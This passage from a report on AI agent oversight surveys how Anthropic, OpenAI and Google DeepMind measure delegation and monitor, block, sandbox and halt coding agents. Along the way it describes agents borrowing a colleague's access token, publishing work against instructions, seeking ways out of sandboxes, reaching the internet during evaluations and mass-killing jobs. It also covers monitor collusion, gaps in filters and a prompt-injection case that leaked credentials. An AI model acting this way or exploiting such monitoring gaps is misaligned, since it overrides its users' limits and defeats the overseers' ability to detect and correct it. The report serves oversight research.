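| Subagents started | 0 | 3 | B |
| Planning decisions made by the agent | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | B |

Session B has almost no supervision, but a company that relied on human turns, chains or approvals would conclude that session A had far less. Compared with the August averages in Anthropic's 2025 study, session A has a chain more than twice as long and half as many human turns. Session B looks more closely supervised than the average session from the previous February.

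Counting the signals doesn't help much, since three point to each session as the one with more delegation. Some signals deserve more weight. The planning decisions are closest to what delegation means, so a company might start with those and then ask whether the engineer saw enough of the work to catch a mistake.

Even the planning measure can fail, depending on how the classifier handles the word "yes". If it counts each step the engineer in session B agreed to as his decision, his share of the planning decisions rises from one in ten to ten in ten, higher than in session A. This could easily come up in practice, because the most common reason Claude stops on its own, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches.

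The company could catch session B by recording how long the user took to approve each action and whether he opened the changes before accepting them. If he approved a long command within a second, he can't have read it. A slow approval is weaker evidence, because he might have read the command carefully or been away from his desk. A count of approvals includes neither measure, and because users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests, it would make many sessions like B look well supervised.

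### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its whole research effort it delegates to agents. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch divided the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rated how far it thought current AI automated each task. Epoch called this a best first attempt.

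The scale runs from AL0 to AL5. The table combines the definitions and figures from Mint's account. The AL3 share comes from subtraction, since Anthropic said more than 90% of its AI research and development was at AL3 or above.

| Level | What it means | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | No AI involvement, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
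| AL3, "collaborates" | AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement | None |

In February the share at AL4 had been under 1%. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes of the August figures that Claude leads 26% of the work and also collaborates on about 90%. This wording can be confusing, because the 90% includes the 26%.

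An agent can "lead" the work even though a person still supervises it and writes the prompt, which usually sets the goal. Session B would probably qualify, but Session A probably wouldn't because the engineer directed the agent much more closely.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how sudden the change was. AL3 and AL4 are adjacent levels, and the line between close direction and supervision is blurry. If much of the work was already near the top of AL3 in February, slightly looser supervision would have moved a lot of it into AL4. The size of the jump also depends on how the work is weighted. If an agent leads 26 small tasks out of 100, it leads 26% of the tasks but perhaps only 5% of the hours.

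Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records. A version of Claude rated the work, and people then checked the results, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, a Greek article that draws on the Washington Post. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method in the field.

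It isn't clear in which direction a model's ratings would be biased. Claude might overstate its own role. But in the February 2026 study, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement, and the same error here would make the index too low. If the same version of Claude rated both months, a constant bias would distort the trend less than it would distort each month's figure. A change in the records would be harder to correct. For instance, if staff had started to mention Claude's role more often in Slack, the index would have risen even if they hadn't delegated any more work.

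A company-wide share also isn't enough to answer the question in Anthropic's Risk Report. The index could be 26% because agents lead about a quarter of the work in every research function, with experts closely involved in the rest, or because agents lead nearly all the work in one safety function and less elsewhere. Only the second case might match the circumstance that Anthropic says would undermine its argument. Distinguishing the two would require a breakdown of the index by function.

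### OpenAI's count of interventions

OpenAI published its measurements eleven days before Anthropic's. It used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

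OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably favours work with a clear test of success over open-ended research, where people may need to step in more. It also matters whether the figure is a share of all tasks or only of successful ones. If agents succeeded at 60% of tasks and half of those successes needed help, they would have completed only 30% of all tasks alone.

OpenAI's figure is compatible with Anthropic's 26%. Suppose an agent does six hours' worth of work from a short prompt, and the researcher steps in once to tell it to use a different dataset. OpenAI would count an intervention, but Anthropic could still say that the agent led the task, because AL4 allows for supervision. An agent could also follow a detailed plan for six hours without an intervention and still reach only AL3.

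OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch's categories. Every category grew between January and August 2026, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of the tokens. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. But token counts are a poor measure of decisions, because an agent might write 100,000 tokens of code and then use only 20 to recommend dropping the whole experiment.

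Running time is also a flawed measure of how much work has been handed to agents, because an hour of agent time counts the same whether a researcher specified every step or only the goal. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* nevertheless interprets OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays per human workday as such a measure.

One of OpenAI's indicators is how much researchers ask other teams for technical support, which it can track without agent logs or a model's judgement. Posts in one of the main internal channels for these requests have declined, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This is good evidence that researchers now take many of their problems to agents, but it doesn't show whether they also let the agents decide what to do about them.

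### Work outside the session

Most of these signals require a session, which is a record that links an agent's actions to each other and to the person who started the agent. Anthropic has session records for Claude Code, but says it has no reliable way to group independent public API requests into sessions. For the February 2026 study, it therefore analysed 998,481 API tool calls individually. A company can have the same problem internally when employees write their own scaffolds.

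Without that link, a single human instruction can be counted many times. If an agent makes 200 tool calls after one request from a person, each call may include that request in its history. A model that judges the calls separately could label all 200 as involving a human. Anthropic's classifier judged that 73% of the API tool calls had a human in the loop in some way. The company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because manual checks found that Claude overcounted it in this way. Claude's judgments that no human was involved were nearly always right.

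Conversely, an agent may appear to work alone when a person later reviews everything it produces in another system. The API records would not show that review, and neither would a Claude Code transcript if the review happened after the session ended.

Runs with no human at the keyboard are a bigger problem. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions leaves out non-interactive use, which the company says is a substantial share of activity, and developing a way to measure it is a priority for future work. Leaving it out can even make delegation appear to fall as it rises. For example, a company might have 100 interactive sessions a day, half with two human turns and half with six, for an average of four. If it fully automates the two-turn sessions, the average across the remaining interactive sessions rises to six. People then seem to be supervising more closely, although half the work now runs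 with no human turns. Reporting automated runs separately, as a share of all agent work, would prevent this.

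## How does a monitor review what an agent did?

Suppose the agent in the crash example gets a login error when it tries to open the logs. It searches some configuration files, finds an access token belonging to another engineer, and uses it to read the logs and fix the crash. The engineer who asked for the fix is happy with it and never hears about the token. Offline monitoring gives the company a chance to find out later. A typical pipeline has seven steps:

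1. The company collects the trajectory from the scaffold or from the servers that run the model.
2. Software selects the parts that the monitor will read.
3. The monitor receives those parts along with a policy, a written description of the behaviour it should flag.
4. The monitor scores how serious the behaviour looks.
5. A further filter removes common kinds of false alarm.
6. People read some of what is left.
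7. If they find a real problem, they decide what to do about it.

The token incident can drop out at any of the first six steps, and at the seventh people can still handle it badly.

### What the monitor reads

OpenAI lets its monitor read an agent's whole run, including its chain of thought. In *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. With this access, the monitor could see that the engineer in the example never mentioned the token, that the agent knew whose it was, and which command used it.

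Anthropic divides the work between its completion-only and prompt-reading monitors. The completion-only monitor might see the agent write in its chain of thought that it had found a colleague's token and would try it. But this monitor could not tell whether the engineer had allowed that, because it would not see her instructions. The prompt-reading monitor would see both her instructions and the agent's chain of thought.

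The likely reason for having two is to save compute. If a job has 100 steps, and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 300 of them written by the agent, a monitor has to process 30,000 tokens to read everything the agent writes. A monitor that reads every prompt has to process far more, because the scaffold sends the whole conversation again with each request. It would read 1,000 tokens at step one, 2,000 at step two and so on, for a total of 5.05 million, or about 168 times as many. Reading the finished trajectory once would take only 100,000 tokens, but nobody would learn about the token until the job was over.

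When monitors split the work, the rules that decide what each one reads matter a lot. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that such rules may accidentally send high-risk activity to a weaker monitor. For instance, Anthropic's completion-only monitor reads only completions with extended thinking. If the agent used the token in a step without extended thinking, only the prompt-reading monitor could catch it, and that monitor reads only a sample.

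Giving a monitor the full context also exposes it to planted instructions. Auto mode's check reduces this risk by reading less. The monitored agent could even write such instructions itself. A co-author of OpenAI's account has acknowledged this possibility and said the company needs to watch for it.

### What counts as serious

A monitor that looks only for sabotage might ignore the borrowed token, because the agent was trying to help. If its policy requires it to flag any use of a credential that the user didn't provide, it will catch the token, but it will probably also flag many harmless uses of a shared test login.

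A company can use severity levels to flag both kinds of case but treat them differently. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reserves its highest level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently works towards a hidden goal. Over five months, OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read them all, and at most one for every 10,000 trajectories. The low rate could mean that the monitor rarely raises false alarms, or that OpenAI set the threshold for a moderate alert high enough to exclude some real problems.

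Some monitors give a score instead of a level, so the company has to choose a threshold. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without being noticed, Anthropic (2025) had a monitor rate each trajectory's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. According to its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an attempt escaped detection only if it scored below 30. Anthropic chose that threshold to keep the false-alarm rate under 1%. A lower threshold would have caught more attempts but raised more false alarms.

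Letting a monitor reason before it gives a verdict also affects how much it flags. Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor at first gave its verdict immediately. After Anthropic let it reason first, the share of internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%, according to the company's April 2026 figures. The two percentages come from different periods, so some of the rise may reflect a change in what staff were doing. The reasoning version also caught more on most of Anthropic's tests, so the extra flags weren't all false alarms, but they gave the later stages about three times as much to sort through.

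### Why most flags are false alarms

If bad behaviour is rare, most of what even a very accurate monitor flags will be harmless. Suppose a company runs 10 million trajectories and 100 of them are bad. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of the bad ones. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, that adds about 10,000 false alarms.

The company then runs the flags through a second filter, which keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

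| Stage | Bad trajectories | Harmless trajectories | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the monitor | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second filter | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

The last column, for the two filtered rows, is the precision. For a single monitor with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, where a share *b* of all trajectories is bad, it is

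precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is one in 100,000, so the false-alarm rate affects precision much more than recall does. Perfect recall would still give a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise precision to about 8%. To reach 45% without the second filter, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 90,000 harmless trajectories.

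The filter makes human review practical. At five minutes each, the monitor's 10,090 flags would take one person about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to read. The 181 flags left after filtering would take about 15 hours. But the filter also discards nine bad trajectories that the monitor had flagged. The monitor catches 90% of bad trajectories and the filter keeps 90% of those, so the pipeline's recall is 81%. Another filter of the same quality would lower recall to 73%.

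Removing 99% of false alarms may be optimistic. Each false alarm that reaches the filter is a mistake one model has already made, and a similar model may well repeat it. In Anthropic's April 2026 figures, the second stage removed 95% of the flags from the prompt-reading monitor. The same rate would leave about 505 flags in the example, and if 81 of them were still true, precision would be 16%.

A filter also needs its own policy, which can differ from the monitor's. Anthropic's filter focuses on behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. The company thinks this is probably why the filter dropped two incidents the monitor had flagged, in which Claude Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The filter might drop the borrowed token case for the same reason. Anthropic also says it regularly updates its filters without measuring how this affects recall. An update meant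 to remove a common false alarm could therefore also remove real cases that look similar.

### What people do with a flag

OpenAI says it sends higher-severity cases for human review within 30 minutes. Its Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team review the moderate alerts. The 30 minutes doesn't include the time a reviewer needs to understand the case. An agent making one decision every 80 seconds, the average rate implied by Anthropic's August figures, would make about 22 more decisions in that half hour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster system would be more useful for security and might eventually check actions before they happen.

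At Anthropic, the reviewers are AI control researchers, who study how to use AI models safely even if the models can't be trusted. They read about 50 trajectories a week. A summarisation tool first condenses the flagged transcripts and puts the most worrying actions at the top.

These summaries may affect which transcripts people read more than the filter does. If the filter still removed 95% of the roughly 100,000 weekly flags reported in November, about 5,000 would remain, and people would read 50 of them. For the other 4,950, researchers would see only a model's summary. If the summary of the crash job were "agent resolved a login problem and fixed the crash", it would be accurate, and nobody would have a reason to open the transcript.

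Reviewers can also be wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. Those warnings came from a different monitoring system, but reviewers of agent transcripts could make the same mistake, because someone who has just read 20 false alarms will probably expect the next flag to be false too.

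When Anthropic's staff find strange behaviour, they report it on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. The company is more likely to put a large team on a major problem than on a rare one with no clear route to serious harm. In the borrowed-token case, staff might cancel the token, check what else the agent did with it, and search other transcripts for agents doing the same. Anthropic expects such investigations to lead to quick security fixes where appropriate, and then to changes in how it trains its models.

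Anthropic has not measured how well these investigations work. It expects them to catch blatant misalignment but says they may miss subtler forms when the evidence is ambiguous. The token incident would probably be one of the ambiguous cases.

### What Anthropic changed between 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's descriptions of its pipeline over time show how it developed. These accounts come from Anthropic itself, although METR reviewed the 2025 pilot report. The August row is based on ai.rud.is, except for the number of flags, which is the November figure used above.

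| Report | Monitor | Flags | What narrows them down | What people read each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 pilot | Usually the same model as the agent | About 10 in 50,000 actions a week | A high threshold | The flagged actions |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 10,000 a week | A Claude Sonnet 4.5 filter, then summaries | About 20 transcripts, plus the summaries |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 for both monitors | 1.2% of traffic (completion-only) and 1% (prompt-reading) | A second-stage filter, then summaries | About 50 trajectories |
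| August 2026 | Opus 4.6 (completion-only) and Opus 4.8 (prompt-reading) | About 100,000 a week by November | A second-stage filter | About 50 trajectories |

The biggest change came between the first two reports, when the number of flags rose about a thousandfold. Growth in the use of agents can explain some of this, but Anthropic also changed how it handled suspicious actions. In 2025 it set the threshold so high that only about ten actions a week crossed it, and a researcher could read them all. The researcher would have missed an agent that borrowed a token in a slightly less suspicious way. Anthropic then added a filter and summaries to sort the results, so the monitor could flag many more actions.

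The newer design should miss fewer cases at the first step, but it adds later steps that can also miss them. As of February, Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the Sonnet 4.5 filter that follows it. By April, it had also run a small test of the second stage for the prompt-reading monitor, but not for the completion-only monitor.

The number of flags has grown much faster than the number people read. In 2025, the monitor flagged about ten actions a week, and a person read all of them. By late 2026, there were about 100,000 flags a week and people read about 50 trajectories, or about one flag in 2,000. Anthropic now depends on models for nearly all the judgements that a researcher used to make. This doesn't necessarily make the pipeline worse, because the 2025 threshold discarded an unknown number of bad actions.

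Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 review more than 95% of about 15,000 trajectories from the first week of Claude Opus 4's internal use. A researcher then read the 50 or so that Sonnet ranked as most suspicious. Unlike a threshold, ranking gives reviewers a predictable amount of work. However, if 200 trajectories had been seriously bad, the researcher would still have read only about 50.

### Which model should be the monitor?

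When OpenAI published its account, people objected to the company's use of its newest model to monitor itself, because a model that started scheming might deliberately not report a copy of itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes this kind of collusion among the recognised risks of a monitoring pipeline, because the monitor and the agent are built on the same kind of model.

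A monitor can also share an agent's faults without colluding. If training has taught a model to treat using a colleague's access token as good problem-solving, the same model may not flag this when it reads the transcript as a monitor. This seems more likely than collusion in current systems because it requires no hidden goal or coordination.

One of the account's authors agreed that collusion was a real concern that OpenAI needed to measure, but argued that the most powerful models should do most of the monitoring for now. The author gave two further reasons: several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory, and the main misalignment OpenAI has seen is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to, rather than any longer-term aim.

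The point about task completion is only partly reassuring. A model focused on completing its task should try hard to find bad behaviour when that is the task, but one focused on seeming to complete it might write a plausible review without reading carefully. The argument is also partly circular, because much of OpenAI's evidence about how its models misbehave comes from the monitors. If the monitors were hiding a more serious form of misalignment, the company would see mostly the milder kind. Employees' reports provide a separate check, but only on behaviour that employees notice.

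Using several monitors helps more when they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad trajectories, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same ones, and the second monitor then adds only false alarms. An older model from the same company, used as the second monitor, falls between these extremes because it has different weights but may have learned from much of the same data. A small model trained to imitate a larger one is a poorer choice because it may have copied the larger model's faults.

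Anthropic has used monitors that are weaker than the agents they watch. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was monitoring Claude Mythos Preview, which the company described as significantly more capable than any earlier model. The company has more experience with how an older model behaves, and an older model is less likely to share a fault that appeared only in the latest training run. But it may not understand what a stronger agent is doing. It can recognise that an agent used a borrowed access token, for example, but may miss a subtle flaw in complicated training code.

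There was less need for a strong monitor in 2025. Anthropic thought that a simple monitor based on a much weaker model than Claude Opus 4 would probably catch most of the failures it was worried about, if the monitor covered most internal use. It also found that a weaker model caught synthetic malicious actions about as well as the agent's own model did. This suggests that wider coverage would have helped more than a better model. The argument is weaker for agents that are better at hiding what they do.

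Anthropic has looked for collusion directly. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from settings where Claude models had monitored or graded Mythos Preview, mainly during training and alignment tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's score. Selecting by score could miss collusion, because a colluding monitor would give bad transcripts good scores. The researchers found few cases where the monitor had missed something important, and no signs of deliberate tampering. Anthropic also ran small tests in which a misaligned monitor might want to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. It cautions that another Claude model did most of the grading in those tests, and that the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

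Reading a random sample of unflagged internal transcripts would also help, because it could reveal a common fault that every monitor had learned to accept, such as borrowing tokens.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap, released in June 2026, is the closest thing to a third published account. It treats powerful agents as possible insider threats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). For planning purposes, it assumes that an agent could be misaligned and actively try to avoid oversight.

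Google DeepMind has built a prototype offline monitor for its coding agents and run it on a million tasks, The Decoder reports. The prototype sends suspicious actions to people for review, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026). John Flynn, the company's vice president of security and privacy, said access control, detection and chain-of-thought monitoring were partly in production or underway.

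One of the roadmap's roughly 15 proposed measures is to have a less sophisticated but trusted model read an agent's reasoning, Fortune (2026) reports. A weaker model may be good enough for this if the agent states its plans in plain language, but it would be much less useful if the agent left out the important parts.

A trial on a million tasks is substantial, but it doesn't show how much of Google DeepMind's everyday agent work a monitor reads, or how many flags reach a person. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published more about their working systems. Someone who works on OpenAI's system and helped write its account has said that, as far as they know, other companies' monitoring is behind OpenAI's in resources, coverage and capability. That claim is hard to check because most companies publish so little.

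Even less information is available about Meta and xAI. GovAI knew of only two companies that had published anything, and neither was Meta or xAI. Either may still monitor its agents without saying so.

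## Which actions are checked before they take effect?

An offline monitor may find the borrowed token an hour after the agent used it, which is often soon enough because staff can still cancel the token. If the agent had posted the crash logs on a public website, an hour's delay would matter much more because strangers could already have copies. Companies therefore use blocking checks for some actions. These checks also have drawbacks, so companies have to choose which actions justify them.

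### Actions that nobody can undo

During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, an agent found a better method for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent had been told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's rules and submitted the method to a public GitHub repository. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). But other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

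In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic describes reviewing actions after the fact as a defence against "the threats that we can recover from". Its August Risk Report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Part of the reasoning is that a model that attempted sabotage would probably do so more than once, giving the monitor several chances to detect it.

The April update supports this with a calculation. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each one with probability *p*. The chance that it attacks exactly once is

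*np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

The chance of exactly one attack is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, and for large *n* it is then about 37%. There is also about a 37% chance that the model never attacks, and a 26% chance that it attacks at least twice. So if it attacks at all, it attacks only once about 58% of the time, and this share is higher at lower values of *p*. Anthropic thinks a real model would probably attack repeatedly, but a company can't rely on a second attack to reveal the first if the first does permanent damage.

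Claude Code's auto mode makes a similar distinction. Anthropic explains that the agent can read and search files without a check, because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, because version control lets people review and reverse the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting subagents, go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them.

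### What blocking costs

The most obvious drawback of checking actions before they take effect is delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that when Claude Code asked for approval by default, users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions with the classifier.

False stops are another cost, and they add up quickly. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and a check wrongly stops 0.5% of them. If a person needs two minutes to deal with each false stop, the daily cost is:

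| Agents | Actions | False stops | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.5 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 2,000 | 10 | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 83 hours |
| 30,000 | 15 million | 75,000 | 2,500 hours |

An engineer with one agent would barely notice the time spent approving harmless actions, but a company with 1,000 agents would need about ten people doing it full time. The last row uses the number of agents that Anthropic reported on its main platform in August. The table leaves out the time agents spend waiting for approval, which could be much longer than two minutes if the engineer is in a meeting.

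Auto mode avoids most of this by sending the refusal to the agent instead of to a person. The agent also gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After a mistaken refusal, the agent usually has to retry only once. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If there is no user, it ends the process.

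The limit of 20 stops could be a problem for agents that work for weeks in one session. At a false-stop rate of 0.5%, an agent would reach the limit about every 4,000 harmless actions on average, or every eight days in the example.

People who check actions start to approve them by habit. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. It also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers saw a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt while doing coding work. Only 13.6% refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

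The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an engineer on a live cluster. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. Still, the gap is very large, and adding a human check to auto mode would hardly have helped. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This is probably in part because plans come up less often and give users a real decision to make. The difference suggests that companies should save people's attention for a few important questions.

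### Limiting what an agent can reach

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can use. It makes some actions impossible, so they don't have to be evaluated one by one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace but gives it no network access by default. Users saw 84% fewer permission prompts as a result.

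Network limits also help when the user is the source of the problem. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that included a harmful instruction. Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Auto mode would have little reason to block this because the instruction came from the user, but a network block would stop the data from leaving regardless of who asked for it.

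The programmer Willison (2026) prefers this approach for similar reasons. Writing about auto mode, he said he wanted a productive way to run agents without giving them access to data or tools that could cause harm.

However, useful work often requires that access. The agent in the crash example can't test a fix without starting jobs on the cluster. Anthropic says that each new capability needs its own sandbox configuration, and that anything that needs access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Isolation can also make agents harder to monitor. When Anthropic put its office-work agent, Claude Cowork, in a virtual machine, customers' security software could no longer monitor activity inside it.

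### Judging a tool call before it runs

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages to keep costs down. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff's agents, this stage wrongly flagged 8.5%. The second stage reasons only about the flagged calls, and it reduced the share wrongly blocked to 0.4%.

The second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first would have stopped. On 52 real cases of overreach, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both. Anthropic says this is a big improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but may be worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

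When an agent gives a task to a subagent, its instructions appear to the subagent's classifier as a user's request. Auto mode therefore checks the task at handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It checks the subagent's actions again before the subagent returns its results, in case something the subagent read misled it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, an organisation can write rules that always block an action or always require a person's approval, and these apply before the classifier checks the action. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

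Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Offline monitoring could have detected this only after the jobs were gone.

Those examples are good evidence that the check prevents accidents, but weaker evidence that it prevents sabotage. In April, Anthropic said it used either sandboxing or a blocking classifier for its most autonomous internal agents, but had not tested either against the sabotage scenarios in its risk assessment. It thought Claude Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these measures, and expected them to reduce the risk only slightly.

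### Asking a second person

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to model weights and other sensitive resources. An agent that misused one employee's account would still need someone else to agree. This takes two people's time and makes the person asking wait, so it suits requests that are rare and serious. If the second employee had to handle the 2,500 daily stops in the example, they would probably start approving by habit too.

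It is hard to judge how strictly Anthropic applies its two-person approval rule. The August Risk Report lists the rule as one of ten security controls, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them from the public version without identifying which six.

### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

These checks mainly look at one action or request at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI explained why this was no longer enough. It had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused internal access to the model.

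OpenAI found that each step in a run could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to free up space on a cluster. The agent cancels a job that looks idle, which is routine, and then cancels another every few minutes until it has cancelled 200. A check limited to the current command might approve every cancellation, but a monitor with the full record could detect that the agent had continued long after it had freed enough space and had cancelled every job belonging to another team.

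Such a monitor can't recognise the pattern until it has seen part of the sequence, and by then some of the jobs would already be gone. It can limit harm that builds up over many steps, but it does not replace a check on a single irreversible command.

OpenAI made several changes before it restored access:

- It turned the incidents into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, because its models had been getting worse at this as runs went on.
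- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the agent had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

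This is encouraging, but the account doesn't include a catch rate or the number of tasks. The replays also used situations OpenAI already knew about, so they are a weak test of whether the monitor catches new kinds of failure. One of the missed actions was a command that would have tried to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine. Calling it low-severity may be fair given what happened, but the damage was avoided because the command timed out before it ran, not because the monitor stopped it.

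The user can also tell the agent to continue if the monitor has paused it by mistake. This makes false stops less disruptive, but brings back the risk that users will approve actions out of habit. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it has not said how many there were.

### Stopping the whole run

By late October, OpenAI had a larger system for judging sequences of actions. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring followed by a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer monitors internal use of Codex and frontier training runs. It reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. If something looks wrong,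 an investigative agent reconstructs what happened.

A long-running agent can do a lot in one turn, so OpenAI is moving towards reviews no more than 30 minutes apart. Actions taken between reviews still take effect unless another check stops them.

OpenAI can also shut down a whole research job through a central service called Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (November 2026). Each job has an ID, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before the model can answer. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission. During training, a monitor can itself trigger the stop.

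Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking them again for every answer. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero, but that would barely shorten the total response time because detection currently takes much longer. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitoring system took up to 15 minutes to flag it, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

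If Control Room fails, it blocks all model requests until it recovers. This prevents an outage from leaving agents unsupervised, but it can also halt research across the company. When The Insider reported on it, OpenAI already applied this rule to frontier research and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

Control Room also requires an approved safety justification for any job in which a model acts as an agent. This check comes much earlier than the others and lets people refuse a risky job before the agent has done anything. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues for a similar requirement before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

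### Anthropic's changes in August 2026

Anthropic's announcement of 31 August followed incidents in which Claude models reached real outside systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic said it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

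The company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

Ending the task is much stricter than auto mode's approach. If this classifier wrongly stopped 0.5% of actions, only about 8% of harmless 500-action runs would finish. For 95% to finish, it could wrongly stop only about one action in 10,000. Anthropic has not published the actual false-stop rate. It can probably tolerate more false stops in evaluations than in staff's daily work, because it runs many evaluations hundreds or thousands of times and can repeat a run that ends early.

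Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer classifier. Anthropic asked outside organisations testing models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify their sandboxes before every evaluation, monitor runs continuously, and end any that went out of scope.

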